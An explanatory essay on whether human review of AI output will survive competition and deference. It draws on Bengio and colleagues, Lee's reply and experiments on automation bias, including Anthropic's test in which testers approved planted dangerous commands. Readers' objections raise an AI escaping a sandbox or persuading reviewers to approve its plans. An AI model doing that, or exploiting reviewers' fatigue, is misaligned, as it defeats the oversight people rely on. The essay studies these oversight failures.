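# Will people keep reviewing what AI produces? Competition, deference and human review

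## What do the two sides claim?

In human review of AI output, a person examines what an AI system has produced and can change or reject it before it takes effect. Organisations use it for software, diagnoses, legal filings, reports and plans. It takes time and skilled labour, and AI systems now produce work much faster than people can read it. Researchers and commentators disagree about whether human review will last. Some expect competition and the habit of trusting experts to reduce it to a formality or end it. Others expect mistakes, liability and the need for human knowledge to preserve it.

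Suppose a manufacturer asks an AI system to design a new factory, and within minutes the system produces blueprints, a cost estimate and a building schedule for the chief executive to approve. If she and her engineers read the plan and can send it back, the company has human review. If company rules forbid the contractors to break ground until she decides, it also has a *human in the loop*, meaning that the process cannot finish without a person's decision. A company can have a human in the loop without much human review. The chief executive may have only twenty minutes to read four hundred pages, or she may lack the training to see that the drainage is wrong. Her approval is then *nominal review*, in which a person formally approves the output but lacks the time, information or understanding to find its errors.

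She may also sign because she trusts the source. *Deference* means accepting an output because of who or what produced it, without checking it. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated system's output and discount evidence against it, such as a site engineer's note about soft ground. A vendor, manager or developer makes a *superhuman claim* when they tell her that the system outperforms human experts, whether or not it does. Such a claim could increase both deference and automation bias.

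The company has partial substitutes for her reading. It can run an *AI reviewer*, a system that checks work, including work by another AI. It can also rely on *monitoring*, watching what an AI system does, during or after the fact, rather than reviewing its product before use. Monitoring suits a system that will run the finished plant's heating, but not a foundation, because the concrete will have set by the time anyone notices a fault.

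### The warning about competition

The best-known statement of the pessimistic case takes up only a few sentences in a paper about larger dangers. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), a consensus paper by 25 researchers published in *Science* in May 2024, first describes AI systems that might gain influence by deception or hacking. It then points out that such systems would not need to do either if people freely gave them influence. As AI becomes faster and cheaper than human workers, companies, governments and militaries might have to deploy it widely and "cut back on expensive human verification of AI decisions, or risk being outcompeted".

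Suppose two manufacturers use the same AI planner. One pays a team of engineers to check every plan. The other does not, so its plants cost less and open sooner. If customers cannot tell the difference in quality, or can tell only years later, the careful firm loses orders until its managers copy the rival. This can happen even if nobody trusts the AI and the AI never misbehaves.

Bengio and colleagues wrote "might", and they supported the claim with two earlier works, a paper on harms from increasingly agentic algorithms and a taxonomy of societal-scale risks. Both works are about what could happen, and neither measures whether firms that drop verification actually win. Bengio and colleagues also think governments can change the outcome, and they call for legal accountability for foreseeable harms and powers to restrict AI's autonomy in key social roles. So the passage is best read as a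 forecast of what might happen if nobody intervenes.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) adds a reason why careless firms might escape punishment for a while. The capacity to check work grows more slowly than the capacity to produce it, and firms discount a liability that arrives late, is spread thinly and falls first on customers or partners. The paper also argues that firms that invest in checking come out ahead in the long run, so the outcome depends on how long that takes.

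The pessimistic case rests on willing deference as well as competition. Borretti (2026), in *The Education of a Doomer*, an account of how a former optimist changed his mind, calls the argument from competition the weak version. In his strong version, people willingly give up control because they think the AI will do a better job, and they are right. His evidence is a collection of small observations about people who let AI write for them or treat ChatGPT as an oracle, and it would not persuade anyone already doubtful. The distinction is still useful, because willing deference could reduce review to a formality even in a ministry or a monopoly that has no competitors.

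### Lee's reply

Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, quoted the sentence about verification and called the argument a failure of imagination. He published his reply, *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard*, in the summer of 2025. *Coding agents*, AI systems that write and change software over many steps with little human input, were then still new in most offices, so Lee had very little evidence for his predictions about how organisations would handle them.

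Lee began with a case in which his own review had failed. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, asked his permission before it ran potentially harmful commands. He often did not understand what a command would do or why the agent had proposed it. He got annoyed at approving them one by one, so he gave blanket permission for many of them. Lee granted that this was exactly the dilemma Bengio and Hinton had described.

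Lee's solution was for people to ignore an agent's steps and judge its product. They can do this when the agent can reach only one folder, or works in its own virtual machine, because it can then do little damage along the way. In software, the product typically arrives as a *pull request*, a proposed change to a project that is checked before it is merged. Automated tests run on the change, an experienced developer can reject it, and the company may release it to one percent of users before everyone else. Companies built these procedures to catch human programmers' mistakes, and Lee saw no reason they wouldn't also catch an agent's.

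Lee then argued more generally that organisations already split high-stakes decisions into three stages, in which someone writes a proposal, other people review it, and then someone executes it. Architects circulate drawings before a company builds, and medical scientists send study designs to funders and an ethics board. Lee expected AI to write more of the proposals and help people evaluate them, and he expected human reviewers to keep demanding documents they could understand.

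Lee argues that competition would not eliminate human review, partly because execution usually moves at the speed of the physical world. An AI might draw a perfect blueprint in five minutes, but the factory still takes months or years to build. In a hypothetical project with 24 months of construction, a month of review adds about 4 percent to the total time. But if an agent writes a software change in five minutes and deploys it in another five, an hour of review makes the whole process seven times as long. The factory is therefore a favourable example for Lee's argument. A reader objected that a bodyguard or an army cannot wait for approvals, and Lee conceded that combat is one of the harder cases.

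He also pointed out that an executive who approves a bad decision in banking, health care, aviation or drug manufacture can face financial, professional and legal consequences, while nobody loses a job for asking for too much documentation. Many of these organisations could already be far more productive if they cut their own bureaucracy, but they have not done so. This is probably the best evidence in the article, because it describes what firms under competition do now. However, it explains why firms would keep requiring a signature better than why the person signing would keep reading. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" to describe how the human in an automated system may end up absorbing the blame when the system fails. The Straits Times' *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI* applies the term to office AI. A firm that mainly wants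 someone to blame does not need to give that person time to read.

Lee's remaining argument is that reviewers may know things the AI doesn't. A chief executive who sees the blueprint may realise that she left an important goal out of her instructions. A contractor or a local official may know something from a private conversation that no AI system has on file. On this view, even a brilliant planner will get details wrong on the first try, and consulting people improves the plan. Whether human context stays this valuable as AI improves is an empirical question.

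Lee expected some organisations to supervise their agents badly, thought a video game startup might skip formal code review, and allowed that AI could nudge cautious organisations towards more risk. But he found it implausible that competition would force high-stakes industries to abandon human review altogether. Bengio and colleagues had warned of cutbacks to review. Both could be right, since a bank could halve the hours it spends on checking and still require every signature.

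### The readers' objections

The sharpest challenge came from a reader commenting on Lee's article, who argued that people defer to experts all the time. The reader predicted that workers will defer to AI if managers and vendors keep telling them about a "superhuman AI", and pointed out that lawyers, academics and journalists have already accepted false statements from AI without checking.

Lee replied that the example of the lawyers supported him. He agreed that some had filed briefs without checking them, but said that some of those lawyers got into serious trouble and the profession learned that it must double-check what a language model writes. He was describing *institutional feedback*, the process by which a damaging mistake leads an organisation or profession to change its practice. His argument required only that individuals' failures be visible and painful enough for others to take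 note, not that individuals be vigilant.

The reader accepted part of this and narrowed the disagreement. Law and medicine, the reader wrote, have governing institutions that push back on bad use, while Lee seemed to be claiming that businesses and consumers in general would eventually correct themselves too. That is a fair account of the disagreement. A court sees the brief, an opposing lawyer has every reason to look for errors in it, and the person who signed it is easy to find. An internal sales forecast has no opposing side checking it for errors. Lee asserted that feedback had worked roughly this way so far and that he saw no reason for that to change. That is a reasonable starting point, but in August 2025 there was not much of a record to support it.

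Other readers challenged an assumption that Lee stated only in his last sentence, where he wrote that he does not really believe in fast takeoffs or superintelligence. (Superintelligence means AI far more capable than any human. In a fast takeoff, an AI rapidly increases its own intelligence and leaves humanity behind.) One reader thought he should have said so at the start, because the argument fails without that assumption. A sandbox works only if the AI cannot hack its way out, and human approval works only if the AI cannot talk people into approving. Another reader asked why an AI could not eventually become better than the chief executive at noticing the forgotten design goal.

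A reply in the thread attributed the dispute to different intuitions, with some people thinking that intelligence overcomes nearly every obstacle and others that knowledge, relationships and physical resources matter more. That explanation seems too simple, because some of Lee's reasons depend less than others on how capable AI can become. Concrete sets at the same speed whoever designed the building. An executive would still fear a lawsuit even if the AI planner were brilliant, although a court might come to excuse her for trusting it. More capable AI could do more to weaken the argument from context, and most to weaken the assumption that a reviewer can find the errors.

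The objection also works without superintelligence. The reader who raised it suggested that an AI could win approval simply by producing good plans very reliably. Willison (2023) quotes the writer Cory Doctorow on the same worry, that if the machine is right nearly all of the time, its supervisor loses the ability to spot the exceptions and checking is reduced to pressing the green button.

### A broader forecast: work as control

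Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a conclusion close to Lee's. In their 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI to electricity and expect its effects to spread over decades. Factory workers once did mostly manual labour, and many now monitor lines, program machines and manage quality checks. Narayanan and Kapoor predict a similar shift in work generally, with a growing share of jobs consisting of specifying what AI should do and controlling it. They expect market forces to drive most of this, because they think poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business.

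They agree with Bengio and colleagues on one point. They use "human in the loop" in a stricter sense than the one above, for a system in which a person must approve every AI decision or action. They write that such a system loses much of the benefit of automation, so in most cases either the human becomes a rubber stamp or a less safe competitor wins. They prefer periodic audits, monitoring that calls in a person when something looks wrong, narrow access rights, automatic cut-offs and reversible actions. Lee's blanket permissions fit this prediction. Nobody in this debate defends approval of every step, so the dispute is about finished products and consequential decisions.

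Narayanan and Kapoor also take races to the bottom seriously. Steamboats, mines, meatpacking and early aviation all had them, because companies could leave others to bear the harm from poor safety. Narayanan and Kapoor credit regulation with ending these races. Their modern example is self-driving cars, where the cautious Waymo outlasted the more aggressive Cruise and Uber's lax self-driving unit. This is a small sample from an industry where failures are public and a regulator can revoke a licence. They leave military AI out of their analysis.

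Narayanan sounded less relaxed in a keynote published as *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026). He still expected work to move from building things towards evaluating them, and he listed understanding code well enough to be accountable for it among the software tasks that AI does not compress. But he warned of a "black-box temptation", in which people hand an agent a task, take the result and gradually give up control, and he said that keeping people in charge would take policy, politics and hard work. Unger and Narayanan go further in *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, where the position becomes at least as much a proposal as a forecast. They argue that economic incentives and the culture of computer science now push research towards full automation, and that people should deliberately steer it towards collaboration.

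### Three outcomes and six premises

The question of whether people will keep reviewing has at least three possible answers. The manufacturer might keep effective review, in which its engineers have the time and knowledge to find a serious fault and the authority to stop the project. It might keep nominal review, in which people still provide every signature but nobody is able to catch the fault. Or it might remove review and send the AI's plan straight to the contractors.

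Two quantities tell these apart. The *review rate* is the share of outputs that at least one person other than the author has examined. The *detection rate* is the share of serious errors in reviewed outputs that the reviewer finds. If a firm picks outputs for review at random, the share of all serious errors that it catches is simply

review rate × detection rate.

Suppose 1,000 plans contain 50 serious errors. A firm that reviews every plan but detects only 10 percent of the errors catches 5. A firm that reviews one plan in five at random and detects 80 percent of the errors in those plans catches 8, and it would catch more if it could pick out the risky plans. A firm can therefore catch more errors while reviewing fewer plans, and it can keep reviewing every plan even after its reviewers have stopped catching most errors. This is hard to monitor in practice because companies log approvals,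 which are a poor measure of how many errors reviewers catch.

Several proposals address this gap. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that the presence of an overseer does not make oversight reliable, and that developers urge users to double-check agents but give them almost none of the tools they need to do so. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) recommends rules that require a demonstrated ability to override the system. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, suggested in the talk *Keeping Humans in the Loop* that an AI should have to teach the approver the reasons for a consequential action and its pros and cons, perhaps with a quiz at the end. He expected a lot of pressure to drop the requirement because it would slow things down.

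Which outcome to expect, and in what kind of work, depends on six premises that evidence can test:

- Individual reviewers defer to AI, and defer more once they have heard that it is superhuman. The pessimists need this to hold for trained people with something to lose.
- Organisations take the word of vendors and experts about how good a system is. Buyers who run their own tests would blunt a superhuman claim before it reached the staff.
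- Dropping review pays. The answer turns on how long review takes compared with everything else, what an error costs, and how much of that cost returns to the firm that made it.
- Human review still improves the result when the AI is better than the reviewer. If it does not, Lee's argument from context fails, and a firm that drops review gives up nothing but the appearance of care.
- Costly mistakes bring review back. This requires that people notice the mistake, trace it to the missing check and change what they do, and a design flaw in a factory may take ten years to show.
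- Law and liability can keep a person in the process, and can make that person's review more than a signature. A statute can require an approval fairly easily. Requiring someone to understand what she approves is harder, and so is proving afterwards that she did not.

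## Do individual reviewers defer to AI, and does calling it superhuman make them defer more?

The reader who objected to Lee predicted that workers will defer to AI, and that they will defer more if managers and vendors keep calling it superhuman. Experiments support the first prediction. Trained people do give up correct answers for an AI's wrong ones, and people are most likely to accept what an AI produces when they have no firm view of their own. But the rate at which people accept wrong output ranges from about one in eight among trivia players to almost nine in ten among people approving a coding agent's commands. There is less evidence on the second prediction, and it is more mixed.

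### Two kinds of error

An engineer who checks a factory plan with the help of an AI reviewer can make two kinds of error. In an *error of omission*, she misses a problem, such as the lack of a fire exit, because the AI did not flag it. In an *error of commission*, she follows the AI's wrong advice despite evidence against it, for instance by approving a boiler house on soft ground even though she has the site engineer's warning.

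The two errors have partly different causes. In a laboratory experiment, *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), the psychologist Linda Skitka and two colleagues traced errors of omission to lapses in vigilance. They attributed errors of commission to a combination of ignoring available information and believing that the automated aid had better judgement.

Vigilance lapses because attention is limited, and people with several things to do take it away from whatever a machine seems to be handling well. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) recounts how Parasuraman and Manzey used this idea in 2010 to explain findings from aviation, medicine and the military. Vigilance also suffers when errors are rare, as they are in the work of a good AI system. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed in *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (2007) that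 people miss a target far more often when it appears in 1 or 2 percent of images than when it appears in half of them. People also defer more when an output is harder to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education.

Calling an AI system superhuman affects reviewers mainly by strengthening their belief that it is superior. Reviewers who had never heard the claim would still get tired, come across few errors and find four hundred pages hard to check.

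### Doctors who receive wrong advice

The most striking figures come from a 2023 experiment on radiologists by Dratsch and colleagues, which is described in detail in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and rated each one on a standard scale. Beside each mammogram was a suggested rating that they thought came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated the product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figure fell from 82.3 percent to 45.5 percent.

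Clinics would probably soon stop using a real product that was wrong 30 percent of the time, so these figures are a poor guide to how often radiologists make mistakes at work. The comparison between the groups is more informative. Long experience reduced deference considerably, but even the most experienced group got most of the misleading cases wrong.

Language models might increase deference because they argue for their answers in fluent prose. In *Trust or Verify?* (2025), Qazi, Ali and colleagues planned a randomised trial of this in Pakistan, and they reported the results in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The 44 physicians in the trial had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore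 ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half got the recommendations unaltered, while the other half got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. After statistical adjustment, the physicians with flawed recommendations scored 14 percentage points lower on diagnostic reasoning and 18 points lower on whether their top diagnosis was right.

Some of that gap reflects the benefit of good advice rather than harm from bad advice, because the control group received correct recommendations. Even a physician who ignored every flawed recommendation would have scored lower than a colleague who benefited from a correct one. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals that did have a baseline, and wrong AI recommendations pushed accuracy significantly below it.

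In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians in dermatology to answer 16 questions each, first alone and then after reading an AI system's answer and the sources it cited. Accuracy rose from 70.8 percent to 82.6 percent. In 48 of the 736 decisions, the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong. The physicians kept their correct answer in 31 of those cases, or about 65 percent.

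Whether the physicians kept their own answer seems to have depended on the citations. They kept it in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of the cited sources supported the AI's wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. These numbers are small, and the physicians judged for themselves whether a source gave support, so a physician whom the AI had already half persuaded may have read the sources more generously. Still, the result weakens the hope that citations will make review reliable, because these physicians did look at the sources and rate them.

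Other medical studies find much less deference. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a crossover trial in which an AI model showed pathologists a wrong prediction in 120 of 5,264 observations. The researchers counted only 12 observations in which a pathologist did harm by adopting the error. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* describes a trial in which general cardiologists worked with AMIE, a medical AI system from Google, and reported clinically significant hallucinations (statements with no basis in the case) in 6.5 percent of its responses. The paper concludes that cardiologists identify hallucinations most of the time, but the count rests on the cardiologists' own reports, which can leave out hallucinations they failed to notice.

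*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes from ordinary clinics by doctors who had the chatbot's help and doctors who did not. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, so the doctors probably did not copy the AI's assessments wholesale. It is less clear what they did when the chatbot was wrong.

These studies may disagree partly because they used different kinds of errors. Researchers who plant an error choose one that looks plausible, while a model's natural errors include some that any specialist would spot. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the dermatology study also used natural errors.

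### Delegating without looking and accepting after looking

In all these studies a person looks at the AI's answer before deciding. At work, people also decide whether to look at it at all. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied both decisions in the same people. They ran two trivia tournaments in which 23 experienced players formed nine teams and drafted AI teammates from a pool of 16.

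On some questions, any player, human or AI, could buzz in. A team that buzzed in wrongly lost points and its chance at the question, so the humans had to decide beforehand whether to mute their AI teammates. On other questions, the humans first agreed on their own answer, then saw answers from two AI systems, with confidence scores and explanations, before giving a final answer. The tournaments produced 387 decisions about whether to let an AI answer without seeing its answer first, and 1,440 about whether to accept an AI's answer after seeing it.

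The players delegated fairly well but often muted their AI teammates too late. Eight of the nine teams earned more points by muting than they would have by leaving the AI on, and together the teams captured 79 percent of the gain possible with perfect foresight. However, 73 percent of their muting decisions came after the ideal moment, by which time the AI might already have lost them points.

After looking, the players replaced a correct answer of their own with a wrong AI answer only 1.5 percent of the time, and they missed 3.7 percent of their opportunities to adopt a correct AI answer. Gor and colleagues report that players rejected misleading AI advice 88 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for the dermatologists.

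When the players had no answer or little confidence in one, which was about half of all cases, they adopted an AI answer 96.3 percent of the time, though the AI was right in only 73.4 percent of those cases. This is sensible in a trivia game, because a wrong final answer on these questions carried no penalty. An engineer who cannot judge a foundation plan should send it back instead of approving it, but the players had no similar reason to withhold an answer.

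Players abandoned correct answers more often when both AI teammates gave the same wrong answer, at a rate above 10 percent. Adding an AI reviewer might therefore make human reviewers defer more when it makes the same mistake as the AI whose work they are reviewing.

The tournaments were in some ways an easy setting for the humans. The players were skilled and motivated, they learned the correct answer almost at once, and the question writers had targeted known weaknesses of AI. Players got better at picking the right AI answer as the rounds went on. Most people who review reports or plans at work get no comparable feedback.

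### Does it matter what people hear about the system?

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied people who judge a system that knows more than they do. They told the evaluators, accurately, that the AI was usually but not always correct. In the first study, 192 people answered two-choice questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They were right 55 percent of the time on their own and 71 percent after questioning the model. They would have scored 75 percent by always accepting its answer.

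In the second study, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 similar questions and spent about 20 minutes researching each one online. They answered about 74 percent correctly, close to the model's 75 percent. Their research made them more confident in the model's answers even when those answers were wrong. This is worrying for human review because these people had time and access to outside sources, and they appear to have done the research.

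These studies show how people treat an AI with a good reputation. But because every participant heard the same description of the AI, the studies cannot separate the effect of its reputation from the effect of its answers. To test whether calling an AI superhuman makes people defer more, researchers have to show everyone the same output and change only what they say about the AI.

Ming Yin and colleagues came close to testing whether calling AI superhuman makes people defer to it more in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2019). They gave lay participants different figures for a model's accuracy. The stated accuracy affected how much participants trusted the model, but so did the accuracy they observed, which could also change the effect of the stated figure.

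A similar pattern appears in research on whether people prefer advice from algorithms or from other people. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that lay people relied more on identical advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person, an effect they called *algorithm appreciation*. Experienced professionals relied on the algorithm less than lay people did. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) had earlier described *algorithm aversion*. In their experiments, people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes became less willing to use it, even if they had also seen it beat a human forecaster.

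These findings are consistent with each other if people start with some faith in algorithms and lose it quickly once they see errors. Calling a system superhuman would then most influence people who have not yet seen it make a mistake. This supports the pessimists' view, because a very reliable system may take months to make a mistake that anyone notices.

The best evidence on professionals suggests that labels change opinions more than decisions. In *Do as AI say*, Susanne Gaube and colleagues (2021) gave 265 physicians chest X-rays with diagnostic advice written by human experts, but labelled some of the advice as coming from an AI. Radiologists rated the advice lower in quality when it was labelled as AI, yet wrong advice reduced the physicians' accuracy under either label. These physicians deferred to advice in general, without needing to think it came from a superior machine.

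Some of that scepticism remains among physicians who use language models. *Do I Trust the AI?* (2026) reports that they are often sceptical because the model does not show how it obtained the evidence for a diagnosis. The dermatology study suggests that developers can overcome this objection by adding citations, and that doctors will then accept more of the model's answers, whether right or wrong.

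The label seems to matter for lay people, at least at first, but there is little sign that it matters much for experts. This conclusion is tentative because the four experiments that varied labels, stated accuracy or experience of errors all predate ChatGPT, and none of them told a professional, week after week and with her manager's endorsement, that a system outperforms every human in her field. A system's actual ability may matter more than any claim about it. Recchia and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Khan and colleagues in which an AI model argued for the wrong answer half of the time. Judges agreed with stronger models more often, so they made more mistakes.

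### People who underrate the AI and still stop checking

If people simply deferred to AI, they would do about as well as the AI, but they often do worse. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found that access to a language model did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well on its own. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, revised August 2026) measured this effect precisely and found that people give the AI too little weight.

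The economists asked 1,501 people in the United States to judge whether statements from a Wikipedia-based database were true. Each participant judged 30 statements and earned 35 cents for every correct answer, plus a chance at a larger prize. Next to each statement, participants saw a link to a Google search and an AI assessment of the probability that the statement was true, which the economists had derived from OpenAI's GPT-4o. The assessments were calibrated, so about 80 percent of the statements with an assessment of 0.8, for example, were true.

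Call the assessment *x*. A person who always follows the AI answers "true" when *x* is above 0.5 and "false" when it is below, and she is right with probability

max{*x*, 1 − *x*}.

The economists compared this with *V*(*x*), the probability that participants who saw *x* classified the statement correctly. Participants did better than the AI when it was unsure. At *x* = 0.5, they were right 62 percent of the time, while following the AI would have given 50 percent. But whenever *x* was below 0.33 or above 0.69, *V*(*x*) was lower than max{*x*, 1 − *x*}, so participants would have done better to follow the AI. The loss was often small. At *x* = 0.81, participants were right an estimated 79 percent of the time, compared with 81 percent for following the AI.

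Agarwal and colleagues found that participants gave about the right weight to the AI's assessment but too much to their own impressions. For example, 29 percent of the statements that participants marked as definitely false were true.

The same people also made less effort when the AI was confident, spending about 40 percent less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when *x* was 0.5. In this experiment, the reduced effort only slightly lowered the quality of their own information.

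It did more damage in an older experiment, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), which hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 CVs and randomly varied the quality of the AI that advised them. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time and effort on the CVs and assessed them less accurately than recruiters with the worse AI. Agarwal and colleagues treat this as a case in which people's effort is so sensitive to the AI's advice that less precise advice produces better decisions.

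A reviewer can put in less effort and still under-respond to the AI, because she decides separately how hard to look for her own evidence and how much weight to give it when it conflicts with the AI. A confident AI may lead her to look for only ten seconds, and she may then overrate what she saw.

Researchers in the two literatures also count different things. Suppose an AI gets 95 cases out of 100 right and a reviewer overrules it ten times, fixing two errors and spoiling eight correct answers. She ends up with 89 correct cases, so on average she trusted the AI too little. But she caught only two of the AI's five errors, or 40 percent, and an experimenter who looked only at those five cases would say she trusted the AI too much. Telling her to be more sceptical in general might well lower her accuracy, because it wouldn't help her identify which cases to doubt.

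Participants in the fact-checking experiment saw a number that accurately reflected the AI's uncertainty, and it was reasonable to spend less time when that number was close to 0 or 1. The physicians in Pakistan had no similar guide to which three of their six recommendations contained errors.

### Approval fatigue

Lee gave his coding agent blanket permission for many commands because he was tired of approving them one by one. Anthropic calls this *approval fatigue*, and its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how people who have to click "approve" repeatedly stop paying close attention to what they are approving.

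Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Many also avoid the requests. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that approves some shell commands automatically, and nearly all of those rules were broad enough to let almost any command through. About 62 percent had at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

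Most commands are harmless, and a careful reviewer would approve them too, so a 97 percent approval rate does not by itself show that people have stopped reading. To test whether they had, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers, who thought they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) rejected it. Testers caught about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5 percent of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

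Anthropic had an interest in the result, because it published these figures to justify replacing the requests with an AI reviewer, which blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers were also working in a test environment and not on their own code, so they had less to lose than a developer with a live database. Real developers may do better than 13.6 percent. But the artificial setting probably doesn't fully explain the decline over a session, since research on vigilance would predict such a decline.

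Users reject 39 percent of the plans an agent presents, compared with 3 percent of its individual permission requests. This suggests that they read the plans. But some rejections must reflect changes of mind or matters of taste, so the 39 percent rate is weak evidence of how many bad plans people catch. The finding supports Lee's advice to review an agent's product instead of its steps, at least as long as the products arrive a few at a time. A manager who receives fifty plans a day might start to treat them like permission requests.

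### What reduces deference?

In an experiment by Skitka and her colleagues, people showed less automation bias when they were held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Financial incentives seem to help less. Recchia and colleagues told half of the participants in their first study about a possible £6 bonus, and it had no significant effect. This was a weak test, because the bonus depended on how well another AI performed when it imitated the participant's questioning. In the second study, a later wave of freelancers could earn $15 for each correct answer, but freelancers who got no extra help from the AI were 74 percent accurate in both waves. The researchers did not assign people to waves at random, and they changed other instructions at the same time, but a large effect of pay would probably have shown up.

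Another remedy is to make reviewers record their own judgement before they see the AI's. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this and other ways of making people stop and think in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Together, these designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing people an explanation, but people liked the most effective designs least. In medicine the order seems to matter less. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, whether it gave the first opinion or the second. The dermatologists in the citation study all recorded their own answers first, but still gave up about a third of their correct answers when the AI was wrong. The study had no group that saw the AI's answer first, so we can't tell whether committing first helped.

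Explanations have a poor record of protecting people from AI errors. *AI Consilium* also cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate and visual explanations did not remove the effect. Recchia and colleagues had somewhat better results when they showed people arguments for both possible answers. This improved accuracy on the questions the AI got wrong, although the overall gain was not significant. Giving people a list of AI-written questions to research did not help.

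Expertise in the subject looks more useful than training about AI. The physicians in Pakistan had 20 hours of AI training and still did markedly worse with flawed advice. In a simulation of breast imaging decisions with 20 residents, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found that more radiological training strongly protected against automation bias (odds ratio 0.09). That effect is too large to take at face value from so few people, but its direction matches the experiment on radiologists. An organisation cannot apply this remedy quickly because training a specialist takes years.

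Organisations can counter the rarity of errors by planting known ones in the work that reviewers see, then telling reviewers which ones they missed. Wolfe and colleagues tried several ways of getting people to find rare targets, and most failed. Short retraining periods in which targets were common and people got full feedback did work. Participants continued to perform better when targets became rare again and the feedback stopped. They were searching images, however, and reading a contract or a software change is a different task. Anthropic used planted commands only to measure vigilance and did not test whether feedback on them would improve it. Measurement alone is still valuable because it gives an organisation an estimate of its reviewers' detection rate.

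## Do organisations take vendors' and experts' word for it?

An organisation can defer to an AI system even when its employees are sceptical. If a manager buys a system on the vendor's word, staff may lack the authority to reject its output or the means to prove it wrong. Something like this happened with the British Post Office's accounting software, a sepsis warning model in US hospitals and a consultant's report to the Australian government. An academic exposed the errors in the report within seven weeks, while the Post Office's accusers needed about twenty years to win in court, largely because of differences in who had access to the evidence. Many buyers test AI themselves, but testing before purchase does little to control how people use the product afterwards.

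### Why a buyer defers

Suppose a hospital wants to check a vendor's accuracy figure for a model that predicts which patients will deteriorate. It needs the records of past patients, analysts who can work with them and several months. The vendor has already done a study, but it may treat the details of the model as a trade secret. Expert advice is even harder to test, because clients often hire experts for knowledge that they themselves lack. Economists call such services *credence goods*, meaning that buyers cannot judge their quality even after using them.

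The manager who chooses the model may also have less reason to test it than the hospital does. Say there is a 10 percent chance (*p*) that the model is bad, a bad model would cost the hospital $2 million (*L*), and a test that would reliably expose it costs $50,000. The test is worth

*p* × *L* = $200,000

to the hospital, which should therefore pay for it. But the manager may care mainly about *s*, the share of the loss that people will blame on her. If she buys an unknown product, *s* could be close to 1. If she buys what most other hospitals use, it might be 0.1, and the test is then worth only *p* × *s* × *L* = $20,000 to her. In *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990), the economists David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein modelled managers who ignore their own information and copy others for this kind of reason, since a mistake that everyone makes does less damage to a reputation.

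Once the system is running, anyone who objects has to prove that it is wrong. A nurse who thinks its alerts are useless has only a few dozen patients as evidence against the vendor's study of several hundred thousand. She may be right, but she would need the hospital's data and an analyst's time to show it, and the manager who bought the system controls both.

### The Post Office and Horizon

Horizon was conventional accounting software, not AI. Fujitsu supplied it to the Post Office, a state-owned company, and branches across the United Kingdom began using it around 1999. When Horizon showed a cash shortfall at a branch, the Post Office held the local branch manager, or subpostmaster, responsible. From about 2000 to 2013, it pursued subpostmasters for losses that flaws in the software had caused, and about 1,000 people were convicted, according to Southern Riverina News' *Suffering of UK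 Post Office scandal laid bare in report*.

The Post Office and Fujitsu vouched for the software, but the subpostmasters doubted it. The subpostmasters could see that the figures were wrong, but not why. BTW Media's *Fujitsu Horizon and the supplier record behind a public accounting scandal* notes that Fujitsu controlled important technical evidence that decisions to prosecute depended on.

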